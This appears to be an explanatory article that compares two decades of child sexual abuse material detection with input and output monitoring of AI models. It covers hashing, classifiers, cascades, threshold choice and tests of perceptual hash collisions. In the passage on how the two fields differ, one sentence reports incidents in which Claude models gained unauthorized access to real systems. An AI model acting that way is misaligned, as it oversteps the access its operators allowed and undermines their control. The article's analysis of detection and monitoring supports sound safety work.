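# Lessons from two decades of child exploitation detection for monitoring AI inputs and outputs

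## How child exploitation detection and AI monitoring work

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, video or other files that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Online platforms have searched users' uploads for it since the 2000s. Many also look for grooming, in which an adult contacts a child and builds trust in order to abuse them. In the United States, platforms send what they find to the CyberTipline, a reporting hub run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

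Companies that offer AI models now run similar checks on what users send to a model and what the model returns, either during the exchange or afterwards. This is called input and output monitoring. The companies look for child exploitation, as well as help with weapons, cyberattacks and other harms.

### One image on a platform

When a user uploads a photograph to a storage or messaging service, the service can compute a hash, a short string of digits that serves as the file's fingerprint. It then compares the hash with a hash list, a shared database of fingerprints of material that people have already confirmed as abusive. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays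 similar when someone resizes, compresses or lightly edits the image, and the service treats two images as a match if their hashes are close enough. Neither kind identifies what the picture shows. In Ofcom's example, similar photographs of two different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

Material on a hash list is called known material, and it makes up most of what platforms report. Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, wrote that about 90% of the imagery Google reports is known material. Google takes hashes from NCMEC, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and other bodies. Its staff check each hash before adding it to the company's system, because a wrong entry could flag innocent users every time the matching image turned up.

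Abusive images that are not yet on any list are called novel material, and only a classifier or a person can find them. A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a file, message or conversation is to belong to a forbidden category. Here it has to distinguish abuse from innocent images, such as a child playing in the bath. According to Jasper, a specialist at Google reviews every new image the classifier flags before the company reports it. Companies then hash the confirmed image and can share the hash, as *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, from an industry alliance called the Tech Coalition, describes. Any company whose list includes that hash can then detect the image as known material.

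Companies differ on whether a person reviews hash matches before reporting them. In a court case summarized by the blog Cybercrime Review (2013), AOL reported matches to NCMEC without any employee opening the image. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed 66 people from platforms, NCMEC, the police and elsewhere, and found that companies consider the strain on moderators and the size of their teams when deciding whether to review matches. One company switched on a perceptual hashing tool and within 90 minutes had enough matches, many of them false, to occupy its moderators for eight months. Skipping the review creates more work for police, since many American officers believe they need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has viewed.

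Google then removes the material, often suspends the user's account, and lets the user appeal to a member of its child safety team. It also files a report. US law requires companies to report such material once they know of it, but does not require them to search for it. Google's *What is CSAM?* explains that the report may identify the user or the child and may include the file.

NCMEC staff try to locate the people involved, then pass the report to one of 61 regional police task forces in the United States, to a federal agency or to police abroad. A task force may investigate, hand the report to a local department or drop it. A report is actionable if it has enough information about a suspect, victim or source for someone to act on it, but even a complete report can be hard to prioritize. Grossman and colleagues describe two reports, each about one person uploading one file, that look nearly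 identical to an officer, although investigating one would produce nothing and investigating the other would uncover a child whom the uploader is abusing now.

The process for grooming is similar but less smooth. There is usually no file to fingerprint, so software must score the conversation. At least in 2024, the reporting form had no structured field for chat, so platforms either pasted the messages into a free-text box or attached them as a file, which raised the warrant problem again.

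### One request to an AI model

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has described the design of its checks in some detail. It trains the model to decline certain requests and also runs classifiers, which are separate AI systems. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for two models released in 2026, explains that the checks cover every request and everything else the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

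If the request passes, checking continues as the model answers. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the input and another that read only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some harmful answers look innocent to a classifier that has not seen the question. It replaces the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each new batch of generated text together with the preceding conversation.

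Running a strong classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute. The design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a lighter classifier in front of the strong one. In one version, the lighter classifier screened all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. Many false alarms were acceptable at this stage because flagged traffic got a second check instead of a refusal. Their final design saves more compute by using a linear probe as the first screen. The probe applies a simple formula to internal activations that the model already computes while writing.

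When the checks find a problem, the service may block the answer, either before it starts or partway through. It may instead add instructions that steer the model away from harm, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes. Or it may use a fallback, passing the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In autumn 2026, biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 could go to Claude Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity could go to the older Opus 4.8. The service notified the user of the switch.

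Some misuse is visible only across many exchanges. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Its staff also use software that summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for patterns across an account. Staff may warn the user or close the account.

Both pipelines apply when somebody uploads an abusive image to a chatbot. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes hash matching on uploads, a classifier from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn for novel images, and checks on the wording of prompts. Human experts review a case only after a classifier has flagged it. OpenAI then bans the account and reports it to NCMEC, even if the user only asked for such material. The CyberTipline doesn't cover the question about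 a virus, so the company has to decide for itself what to do about the person who asked it.

### Flags, thresholds and errors

A flag is an automated decision that an item needs blocking, review or reporting. The system raises one when a score or a distance crosses a threshold that someone at the company chooses. A looser threshold flags more harmful items but also more harmless ones.

Companies make this choice in different ways. To limit the effect on ordinary users, Cunningham and colleagues first set the stronger classifier so that, run alone, it would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then measured how well the whole system withstood attacks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately blocks some biology requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin.

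Four measures describe how well a setting works, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose a platform receives a million harmless images and 200 abusive ones. Its system flags 180 images, of which 150 are abusive.

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 150 of 180, or 83%.
- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the system flags: 150 of 200, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags: 30 in a million, or 0.003%.
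- Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly harmful, here about 0.02%.

The same 30 mistakes make up 17% of the flags but only a tiny fraction of the uploads. Jasper calls Google's false positive rate "incredibly low", without giving a figure, but that rate measures mistakes as a share of uploads. A reviewer can't use it alone to work out how many of the day's flags will turn out to be wrong.

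### How the tools arrived

NCMEC opened the CyberTipline in 1998. Hash sharing began in 2006, when NCMEC and a group of internet companies agreed to compare uploads with fingerprints of images that platforms had already reported. NCMEC vice president Shehan recalls in *Eliminating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2016) that these early exact hashes matched only identical files. Microsoft later explained that a slight change to a photograph was enough to prevent a match.

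Microsoft (2009) announced PhotoDNA that December, a perceptual hash it had developed with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. Farid has written that the developers targeted only the redistribution of images already identified because finding every form of CSAM was not technically feasible. In 2012 Thorn led the creation of a platform for companies to pool their hash lists, and NCMEC took it over two years later.

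A person must find each image before it can be added to a hash list. Later in the 2010s, Google released a free classifier for images not on any list, which the security news site Naked Security presented as a solution to that problem. Classifiers have spread more slowly than hashing. In the Tech Coalition's 2023 survey, 89% of member companies used at least one image hash-matcher and 57% used a classifier for new material. Grooming detection has since become part of the standard toolkit. For example, Anthropic's guidance refers developers to Thorn's Safer, which combines hash matching with classifiers for new images and signs of grooming.

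The AI safeguards are much newer. Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers paper in January 2025 and the exchange classifier a year later. Fable 5, which can fall back to a weaker model, followed in June 2026.

### Where the two fields differ

Four differences bear on whether the experience of the older field is any guide to the newer one.

The first concerns timing. A platform receives an image after somebody has made it, which for a photograph means after the abuse. The platform can still keep the copy from spreading; TikTok, for instance, scans uploads before anyone can view them. An AI provider can stop harmful content before it exists, by refusing the request or by cutting off the answer while the model is writing. This applies only to what the model generates; when a user uploads an existing file, the provider is in the same position as any platform.

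Many AI requests are also dual-use, meaning the answer could help with legitimate work or serious harm. Some images are borderline, but sharing CSAM is a crime in the United States whatever the sharer's intent. Requests about biology are harder to classify. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. The wording of a request may not reveal who is asking and why, which would settle whether it is legitimate, and a capable adversary will try to make a dangerous task look like routine research.

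Hash matching works because people share the same files repeatedly. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that several hundred thousand images are in repeated circulation. A language model generates new text for each answer, so there is no list of known copies to match against, and monitoring relies on classifiers instead. AI-generated images can circulate and be matched like other images, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* notes that NCMEC already offers a hash list of such material. But hash matching may be becoming less effective for images too, since generative tools could produce more unique images than any list can keep up with.

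Finally, AI monitoring may cover the model as well as the user. On a platform, the suspect is a person with an account. But AI models now act on computers with some independence, and in July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Closing a user's account does not fix a fault in the model, and there may be no malicious request for a classifier to detect.

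### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory tests supply the error rates needed to calculate what a tool's errors imply when harmful items are rare. The tester knows the right answer for each item and can calculate precision and recall directly. But the test measures only one component, on a sample that someone assembled. A good result for a hash function doesn't show whether reviewers can keep up with the matches or whether police can use the reports. The law also limits such tests. OpenAI points out that stress-testing a model with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the United States.

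Operating records cover the whole system at its real scale, but they lack ground truth, an independent record of which items were harmful. Brooks (2026), in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, states that automated detection accounted for 99.57% of the content Google reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025. This figure doesn't measure recall because it excludes material that nobody found.

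Appeals are no better as a measure of error. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans. About 4% of appeals succeeded, but the vast majority of banned users never appealed, and the figures don't show how many of them were wrongly banned. Even simple counts can be hard to interpret. OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and warns that several may concern the same person or file.

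In the AOL case, the court held that NCMEC had violated the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, by opening an image that no AOL employee had opened. By skipping that step, AOL created a constitutional problem for the investigation, but we can't tell from one ruling how often this happens.

Interviews and studies of reviewers can explain why a system fails in practice, but they are limited to people who agree to talk. Roughly a quarter of the people Grossman and colleagues approached agreed, and nearly all the American police officers they interviewed specialized in crimes against children. Statutes establish what companies must and may do, which can differ greatly from what they actually do. For example, under the same reporting law, Facebook filed 17.8 million reports in 2023 and Apple filed 267.

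## The arithmetic of searching for rare events

To work out how many of the day's flags are wrong, a reviewer needs the prevalence and the recall as well as the false positive rate. Call these p, r and f. Out of N items, pN are harmful, and the system flags a share r of those. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags a share f of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels:

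precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a service checks a billion items, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful items, but it also flags about a million of the 999,990,000 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore receive over a million flags, of which 0.9% are correct.

Raising recall hardly improves precision, which would still be only 1% if the classifier found all 10,000 harmful items. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more, because that rate applies to nearly all of the billion items. For half the flags to be correct, false positives would have to fall to 9,000, which requires a false positive rate of about 9 in a million, less than a hundredth of the original.

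Computer security researchers encountered this problem early. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that logs a million records a day and has two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. The prevalence is 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%, and at 1 in 1,000 precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms, even if they had time to check each one. If so, low precision eventually reduces recall as well.

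### Real traffic and published error rates

The invented prevalence of 1 in 100,000 may be too high. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or about 1 in 370,000. The true prevalence is higher by an unknown amount, since this counts only what Microsoft found. At a prevalence of 1 in 370,000, about one in 400 of the classifier's flags would be correct.

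Hash matching still works with such numbers because its false positive rate is far lower. In the data Google submitted for 2024, its hash matching flagged 1,834 items and human reviewers did not confirm 10 of them, a precision of about 99.5%. If Google found CSAM at the same rate as Microsoft, that would be roughly 15 false matches per billion harmless items. Yubo, a social app, uses classifiers to look for grooming and new CSAM, and its moderators took no action on 13% of flags that year. That is still high precision, but a company can achieve it by setting a strict threshold and missing more cases, and the 13% doesn't measure how much grooming went undetected.

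The Commission's report treats 99% precision for Thorn's classifier as equivalent to a 0.1% false positive rate, but these are different measures. With 90% recall, both figures can be true only if about 10% of the items are abusive. That might be the case in a test set, but the share in ordinary email is far lower.

The same confusion can change an estimate by a factor of thousands. Computer Weekly's *Proposals for scanning encrypted messages should be cut from Online Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a 10% false alarm rate for grooming detection. The Commission applied the 10% to a million grooming messages and got 100,000 false alarms. Its critics Anderson and Gilbert applied it to the 10 billion texts that Europeans send each day and got a billion. The Commission's figure is about right if 10% of flagged messages are harmless, but if the software flags 10% of all harmless messages,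 the critics are right and no police force could use the results.

Prevalence also depends on whom the system searches. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, reports that German prosecutors tested classifiers on material already seized from suspects and found false positive rates of 5% to 7%. The developers had accepted these rates in order to miss fewer abusive files. Suppose such a tool has 95% recall and a 6% false positive rate, and that a tenth of the files on a suspect's disk are abusive. Then 64% of its flags are correct, and an investigator saves a lot of time. On traffic like Microsoft's, only about one in 23,000 of the same tool's flags would be correct.

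Published accuracy figures often leave out prevalence. One common summary is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Neither rate depends on prevalence, so the area is the same whether half the items are harmful or one in a million. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out that major validation studies of tools used to assess defendants before trial typically report this area but rarely report the precision at the threshold in use.

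The same caution applies to AI safeguards. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three openly available guardrail models on 13 public datasets. The best model wrongly flagged 6% of harmless inputs and missed 49% of harmful ones. At those rates, if one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the model's flags would be correct. The datasets contain many deliberately difficult inputs, so the error rate on ordinary traffic could well be lower. Faulkner and colleagues also warn that benchmarks may predict real performance poorly.

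### Cascades

One remedy is a cascade of two filters, such as Anthropic's light classifier followed by a strong one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on object detection. A cascade can raise precision as well as save compute.

If the same billion items first go through a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it passes on 9,500 harmful items and about 10 million harmless ones. This is a poor result by itself, but harmful items are now about 95 times as common as in the original traffic. If a second filter catches 95% of the remaining harmful items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it produces 9,025 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Precision is 47%, compared with 0.9% for the single classifier at the same recall of about 90%.

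The false positive rate of a two-stage cascade is generally the product of the stages' rates, here 1% × 0.1%, or 1 in 100,000. The recalls also multiply, so adding a stage lowers the overall recall. The second filter never receives an abusive item that the first one dropped, so designers set the first threshold loosely. Even so, four stages with 95% recall each would together miss almost a fifth of the harmful items.

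The multiplication is valid only if the second filter's rates describe the items that reach it. The harmless items among them have already been wrongly flagged by the first filter, so they may be harder than average to classify. Two classifiers trained on similar images may both flag a photo of a child in the bath as abuse. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools for testing computer security, models this overlap by assuming that the second stage repeats some share of the first stage's mistakes. In the example above, if the second filter repeated one in ten of the first filter's mistakes, about a million false flags would get through and precision would return to 0.9%. The paper recommends a second stage that differs meaningfully from the first, such as a model from another provider or a check on a different type of evidence.

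A human reviewer can provide that difference, and all five companies in the Commission's report combine automated tools with some human review. But at one minute per flag, reviewing the single classifier's output would take about 16,800 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing the cascade's output would take about 320 hours.

### Counting hits per account

Another remedy is aggregation, in which the service flags an account only after several hits. If a user has 1,000 harmless photos, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false hit, the chance of at least one false hit is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The chance of five or more is only about 0.4%. At 90% recall, a user with 50 abusive files will almost certainly reach five hits.

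Among 100 million innocent users, though, 0.4% is still about 370,000 people. Requiring ten hits would reduce that to about 11. Apple's 2021 plan for scanning photos included a match threshold of this kind. Such a threshold again lowers recall, since a user with three abusive files will usually stay below even the lower one.

Some AI monitors check an answer repeatedly as the model writes it and stop it at the first alarm. Fifty independent checks, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, would interrupt about 5% of harmless answers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines false alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at one or more steps.

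Real errors are rarely independent. If family bath and beach photos make up one image in 50, an average false positive rate of 0.1% could consist of a 5% rate on those photos and almost no errors on anything else. A parent with 200 such photos would then expect ten false hits and would have a 97% chance of getting at least five. If a virologist asks an AI model 40 questions a week and a biology classifier wrongly flags a quarter of them, the virologist gets ten false flags a week. A rule that flags accounts by their number of hits would repeatedly pick out the same innocent people, and each new hit would make them look guiltier even though it had the same cause as the last.

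*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows mathematically that correlation between observations doesn't change the expected number of false hits but makes very high counts more likely. By Pollanen's rough calculation, a year of daily observations that stay correlated for about 30 days is equivalent to only about six independent ones.

Unequal exposure has a similar effect. Pollanen compares two neighborhoods of 100,000 innocent people under a system that checks 100 attributes and flags anyone with three matches. Each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching by accident in the first neighborhood and a 2% chance in the second, which is under heavier surveillance. The first gets about 1,400 false alerts and the second about 32,300, so a fourfold difference in exposure produces a 23-fold difference in alerts. Pollanen has not tested these theoretical results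 on a working surveillance system, but the mechanism applies to any rule that counts hits. If errors are independent, a user with 5,000 harmless photos has a 56% chance of five or more false hits, compared with 0.4% for the user with 1,000.

A company could correct for heavy use by counting hits per thousand items instead of per account. This wouldn't help the parent or the virologist, whose hit rates are high regardless of how much they use the service. To clear them, the company needs other evidence, which it could get by having a person look at the photos or by checking where the virologist works.

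Aggregating hits by account can also fail when every hit is correct. According to Wilde, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them were innocent. Other people had hijacked their social media accounts and posted abuse material. More hits on a hijacked account are not evidence against its owner.

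A count of alarms also doesn't measure their severity. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper on scanning people's devices, objects to any simple rule of acting after a fixed number of alarms, because alarms indicate different levels of abuse. A single new photograph can be evidence that a child is in danger now, so requiring four more before acting gets the priorities wrong.

### Choosing a threshold by its costs

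The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose an item has a probability q of being harmful. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful item and F the cost of acting against an innocent person. Acting is worthwhile when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which is the same as:

q > F / (F + M)

If an error-free reviewer checks the item first, nobody acts against the innocent and the only added burden is the review itself, R. Review is then worthwhile when q is greater than R/M. Real reviewers make mistakes, so part of F still has to be counted.

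*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) prices a miss at $50 and an unnecessary human check at $0.42 for a monitor that checks an AI system's drafts. At those prices it is worth reading up to 119 flags to catch one error, so even a queue with 0.9% precision would just pay for itself. The best setup depended on how common errors were. When 2% of drafts contained errors, a single strict monitor was cheapest, but at 20% it was better to send a draft for human review if either of two monitors flagged it. The paper doesn't claim that its prices would transfer to other deployments, and they wouldn't transfer to child abuse detection, where viewing the material can harm the reviewer and each hour of review takes time from other cases.

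A brief block and a police report differ mostly in F. A blocked user of an AI model loses a little time or gets an answer from a weaker model, while a wrongful report can lead the police to investigate an innocent person. Suppose a company considers a missed request for help with a biological weapon to be 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary block. It should then block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being malicious, and nearly all the people it blocks will be innocent. Anthropic follows this logic when it deliberately blocks biology requests that are probably benign. If the company thought a miss was only ten times as bad as a wrongful police report, it should report a user only when the probability of malice was above 1 in 11, or 9%, so it could be right to block a request without reporting the user who made it.

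Britain's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services* take a similar graduated approach to hash matches. A provider with enough confidence in its matching may remove some matched content immediately. Otherwise, it should review the content.

Rare catastrophic misuse and frequent crime also need different detection thresholds. If a billion requests include ten from people who intend to build a weapon, a system with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate stops nine of them, along with about a million innocent requests. Police couldn't investigate a list that long, but a company might accept a million short interruptions. The company can't wait for several hits on the same person, because one answer may be enough to do the damage. With a frequent crime, a system that misses an offender once can often catch them later. If an offender uploads ten abusive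 files and the system has an independent 50% chance of catching each, the chance of missing all ten is about 1 in 1,000. The service can therefore set a stricter threshold for flagging each file and still find most of the people involved. This reasoning doesn't apply when a single file is the only clue to a child in danger.

F isn't constant, either. One block is a nuisance, but a virologist who is blocked a hundred times may be unable to work. Because errors are correlated, a company that multiplies the harm from one block by the number of blocks will underestimate the harm to the people it blocks most.

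The company that chooses the threshold doesn't bear all of the harm from these errors. The *Letter from Public Interest Technologists* (2023), from the US digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), predicted that a proposed EU scanning law would give providers enormous incentives to report too much. The provider pays any penalty for missed material, while the user bears most of the harm from a false report.

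In the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, the charity's IT director fairly objects that critics of scanning demand "an acceptable number" of errors without ever giving one, and that the large numbers of false positives once predicted for PhotoDNA never appeared. Weighing the harm of wrongful reports against the harm of missed cases is one way to arrive at a number, since it forces both sides to state how many wrongful reports they would accept to avoid one missed case. PhotoDNA's record is good evidence for hash matching, where false matches are extremely rare, but it doesn't carry over to classifiers for grooming or new images, which have much higher error rates.

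### Adversaries who adapt

So far recall has been a fixed number, but offenders have a reason to change their behavior once a filter is in place. They may alter the material, spread it over several accounts or move to another service. Suppose the filter had 90% recall in testing, and 30% of offenders then switch to methods it catches only 10% of the time. Recall falls to 66%. Harmless users don't change their behavior, so the million false flags remain and precision falls too. Recall measured before deployment is therefore best read as an upper estimate, unless the testers tried as hard to evade the filter as real offenders would.

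If a filter has an independent 90% chance of stopping each attempt to misuse an AI model, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. The failed attempts leave flags, so counting flags per account is useful as long as the person keeps using the same account.

The Canadian Centre answers that evasion is no reason to give up, and that it still detects tens of thousands of images a day with perceptual hashing. Many offenders evidently don't evade detection, though we can't tell from the count how many do.

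To find out how much harmful material the system misses, someone would have to look at items it did not flag. Reviewers could in theory examine a random sample of all traffic, but at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, they would have to open about 10 million private items to find 100 harmful ones. The resulting estimate would also go out of date as offenders changed their methods. Wilde argues that measuring misses is impossible even in principle for novel material, because nobody can assemble a representative sample of images that nobody has identified. This goes a little too far, since random sampling is possible in theory.

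## Laboratory tests of image fingerprints

Platforms can hardly count the harmful images they miss, so researchers count misses in the laboratory. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) tested two image hashes on more than 200,000 photographs of faces and found far more errors than the official figures for these tools suggest. Some of that gap is real, but some comes from comparing rates that measure different things.

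### How software makes a perceptual hash

Most perceptual hashing software follows the same steps. It first normalizes the picture by resizing it to fixed dimensions, such as 360 by 360 pixels, putting the pixel values on a standard scale and often discarding the color. A large and a small copy of one photograph are then almost identical. Next the software extracts features, such as the average brightness of each region or how sharply the brightness changes across it, and encodes them as a string of bits or a list of numbers, which is the hash.

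Two hashes match if the distance between them is below the threshold. The most common measure is Euclidean distance. For two hashes made of the numbers x₁ … xₙ and y₁ … yₙ, it is:

d = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

If the hash is a string of bits, the service can simply count the bits that differ.

PhotoDNA, Microsoft's 2009 image hash, uses conventional image processing with features its designers chose by hand. It outputs 144 numbers between 0 and 255 (1,152 bits). Two hashes are 150 apart if, for example, each of those numbers differs by 12.5. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, so outside researchers run it with leaked code and can see only its inputs and outputs.

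Facebook, now Meta, released PDQ as open-source software in 2019. It uses a discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, to produce a 256-bit fingerprint.

Apple's NeuralHash, from 2021, produces the shortest hashes of the three, at 96 bits. It extracts features with a neural network that learned from examples which pictures should count as similar. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) reports that Apple's original design matched only identical hashes, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too.

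In the same 2022 paper's tests, the thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1% were loose. Two PDQ hashes could differ in up to 83 of their 256 bits and still match, and two NeuralHashes could differ in up to 9 of their 96.

### Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

Platforms normally hash an image on their own servers after it arrives. In 2021 Apple proposed hashing images on the user's device instead. The phone would hash each photo before uploading it to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage, and compare the hash with a database of hashes of known CSAM from NCMEC and similar organizations. Cryptography would keep Apple from opening any matched photo until the account reached a minimum number of matches. Apple's staff would then look at the matched photos and report the user if they confirmed that the photos were CSAM.

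Apple set the minimum at 30 matches and said that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. The blog post *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, from Educated Guesswork, explains the calculation. Apple had measured a false positive rate of 3 in 100 million. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of 1 in a million and a photo library bigger than any iCloud user's, then calculated how many matches would bring the risk down to one in a trillion. If errors are independent, 30 matches at the assumed rate are enough for a library of about 5.8 million photos. Somebody with 20,000 photos would therefore have a very large safety margin, but it would be smaller for a parent with many nearly identical photos of a child, because errors on those photos would be correlated.

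Within weeks of the announcement, outside researchers extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and constructed unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the version it would use to detect CSAM, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). The security researcher Nicholas Weaver thought the most anyone could do with such pictures was annoy Apple's reviewers. To get an innocent person reported, an attacker would need the secret NCMEC hashes, more than 30 matching pictures and a reviewer who failed to notice the pictures were harmless.

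Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports two pairs of different, unaltered pictures with identical NeuralHashes, found by searching ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. These pairs predate the work of Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who describe it as the first to demonstrate natural collisions of this kind.

Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, and announced in December 2022 that it had canceled the plan. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices. Around the end of 2023, Apple replaced the Mac version with a new one, and has not explained what either version is for.

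### Faces that share a fingerprint

For their main test, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used 202,599 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. They chose faces because CSAM often includes them and because people keep many photos of faces on their phones. They hashed the originals, then four blurred versions of the whole collection, then an equally large set of pictures without people. Whenever two hashes matched, they checked by eye whether the pictures were alike, and they counted unclear cases as correct matches.

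A 96-bit hash has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible values. If all were equally likely, a tester would expect to hash about 2⁴⁸ images, or 280 trillion, before two different ones shared a value. That is far fewer than the number of possible values because each new image can match any earlier one. With the unblurred faces, the first false match came after about 2¹⁶ images, or roughly 70,000. The full set contained 12 pairs of different faces with identical NeuralHashes, while the set without people contained no such pairs.

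In an ideal hash, each bit is 1 for half of all images and is independent of the other bits. NeuralHash came close to this on pictures without people. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 either less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. This bias alone would lower the expected number of images before a collision only to about 2⁴³·⁵. But many of the bits were also correlated, so they carried much less information than 96 independent bits would. Portraits taken from the front have a similar layout, and much of the hash apparently describes that layout instead of the individual face.

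Blur removes more of the detail that distinguishes one face from another. With heavy blur, the first false match came after about 3,000 images, and the full set produced 270 false matches. In two cases, five different pictures shared one hash. Apple's newer version again produced 12 false matches on the unblurred faces, and more than 1,000 on the heavily blurred ones.

PhotoDNA's hash is so long that normally only identical images share one exactly, so a service has to accept near matches. Microsoft doesn't disclose its distance measure or threshold. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used Euclidean distance with thresholds of 150 and 175, the ends of a range that earlier research recommended. The table gives their counts for unblurred faces. The third column is the number of possible pairs, about 20.5 billion, divided by the number of false matches.

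| Hash and threshold | False matches | One false match per | Similar pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical hashes only | 12 | 1.7 billion pairs | 64.7% |
| PhotoDNA, distance 150 | 1 | 20.5 billion pairs | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, distance 175 | 32 | 640 million pairs | 17.8% |

Loosening PhotoDNA's threshold from 150 to 175 found 294 more true matches and added 31 false ones. The extra true matches would not justify the false ones on a real platform, where CSAM is rare and nearly all comparisons are between unrelated images.

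Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results, acknowledged the problems and was looking for solutions. The researchers report constructive discussions with Microsoft. They also state that the PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use, so the leaked code does not seem to have distorted the test.

The miss rates need more caution than the false matches. The NeuralHash figure counts only identical hashes. If Apple's system would also have accepted near matches, it would have missed fewer copies but made more false matches. The miss rates also depend on which images should match. The researchers found at least 4,629 images in CelebA that they thought should match another one. Their examples include identical files and the same photograph with a different filter, but also two separate photographs of one person in a very similar pose. A tool that finds copies of known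 images doesn't need to match two separate photographs. We therefore can't conclude that PhotoDNA misses a quarter of re-uploaded copies, and the true share could be much lower.

The test also used no CSAM. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organizations that hold such material for help but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. CelebA consists mostly of front-facing portraits, and more than 70% of the people in it are white. The researchers accept that error rates on real material may be somewhat lower.

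### Errors per comparison and errors per image

One false match among 20.5 billion pairs sounds negligible. But a service doesn't compare an upload with one hash. It compares it with every hash on its list, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. If c is the chance that a single comparison produces a false match and the list has L entries, the chance that a harmless image matches something on the list is:

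1 − (1 − c)ᴸ, or approximately cL when the result is small

The share of harmless images that PhotoDNA would match depends on the distance threshold and the length of the list. At a distance of 150, c was 1 in 20.5 billion. If the list held 10 million faces as similar to the uploads as the faces in CelebA are to each other, cL would be 10 million divided by 20.5 billion, and about 1 harmless image in 2,000 would match. At a distance of 175, 1 in 64 would match. With a list of 500,000 images and a distance of 150, the rate would be 1 in 41,000.

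People often confuse the two figures, probably because both are called the "false positive rate". Tests of a hash function compare pairs of images, so they produce a rate per pair. A platform operator needs a rate per image to estimate how many of the next million uploads will be wrongly flagged. Converting between the two requires the number of hashes on the list that uploads are compared against, which published accuracy claims rarely mention.

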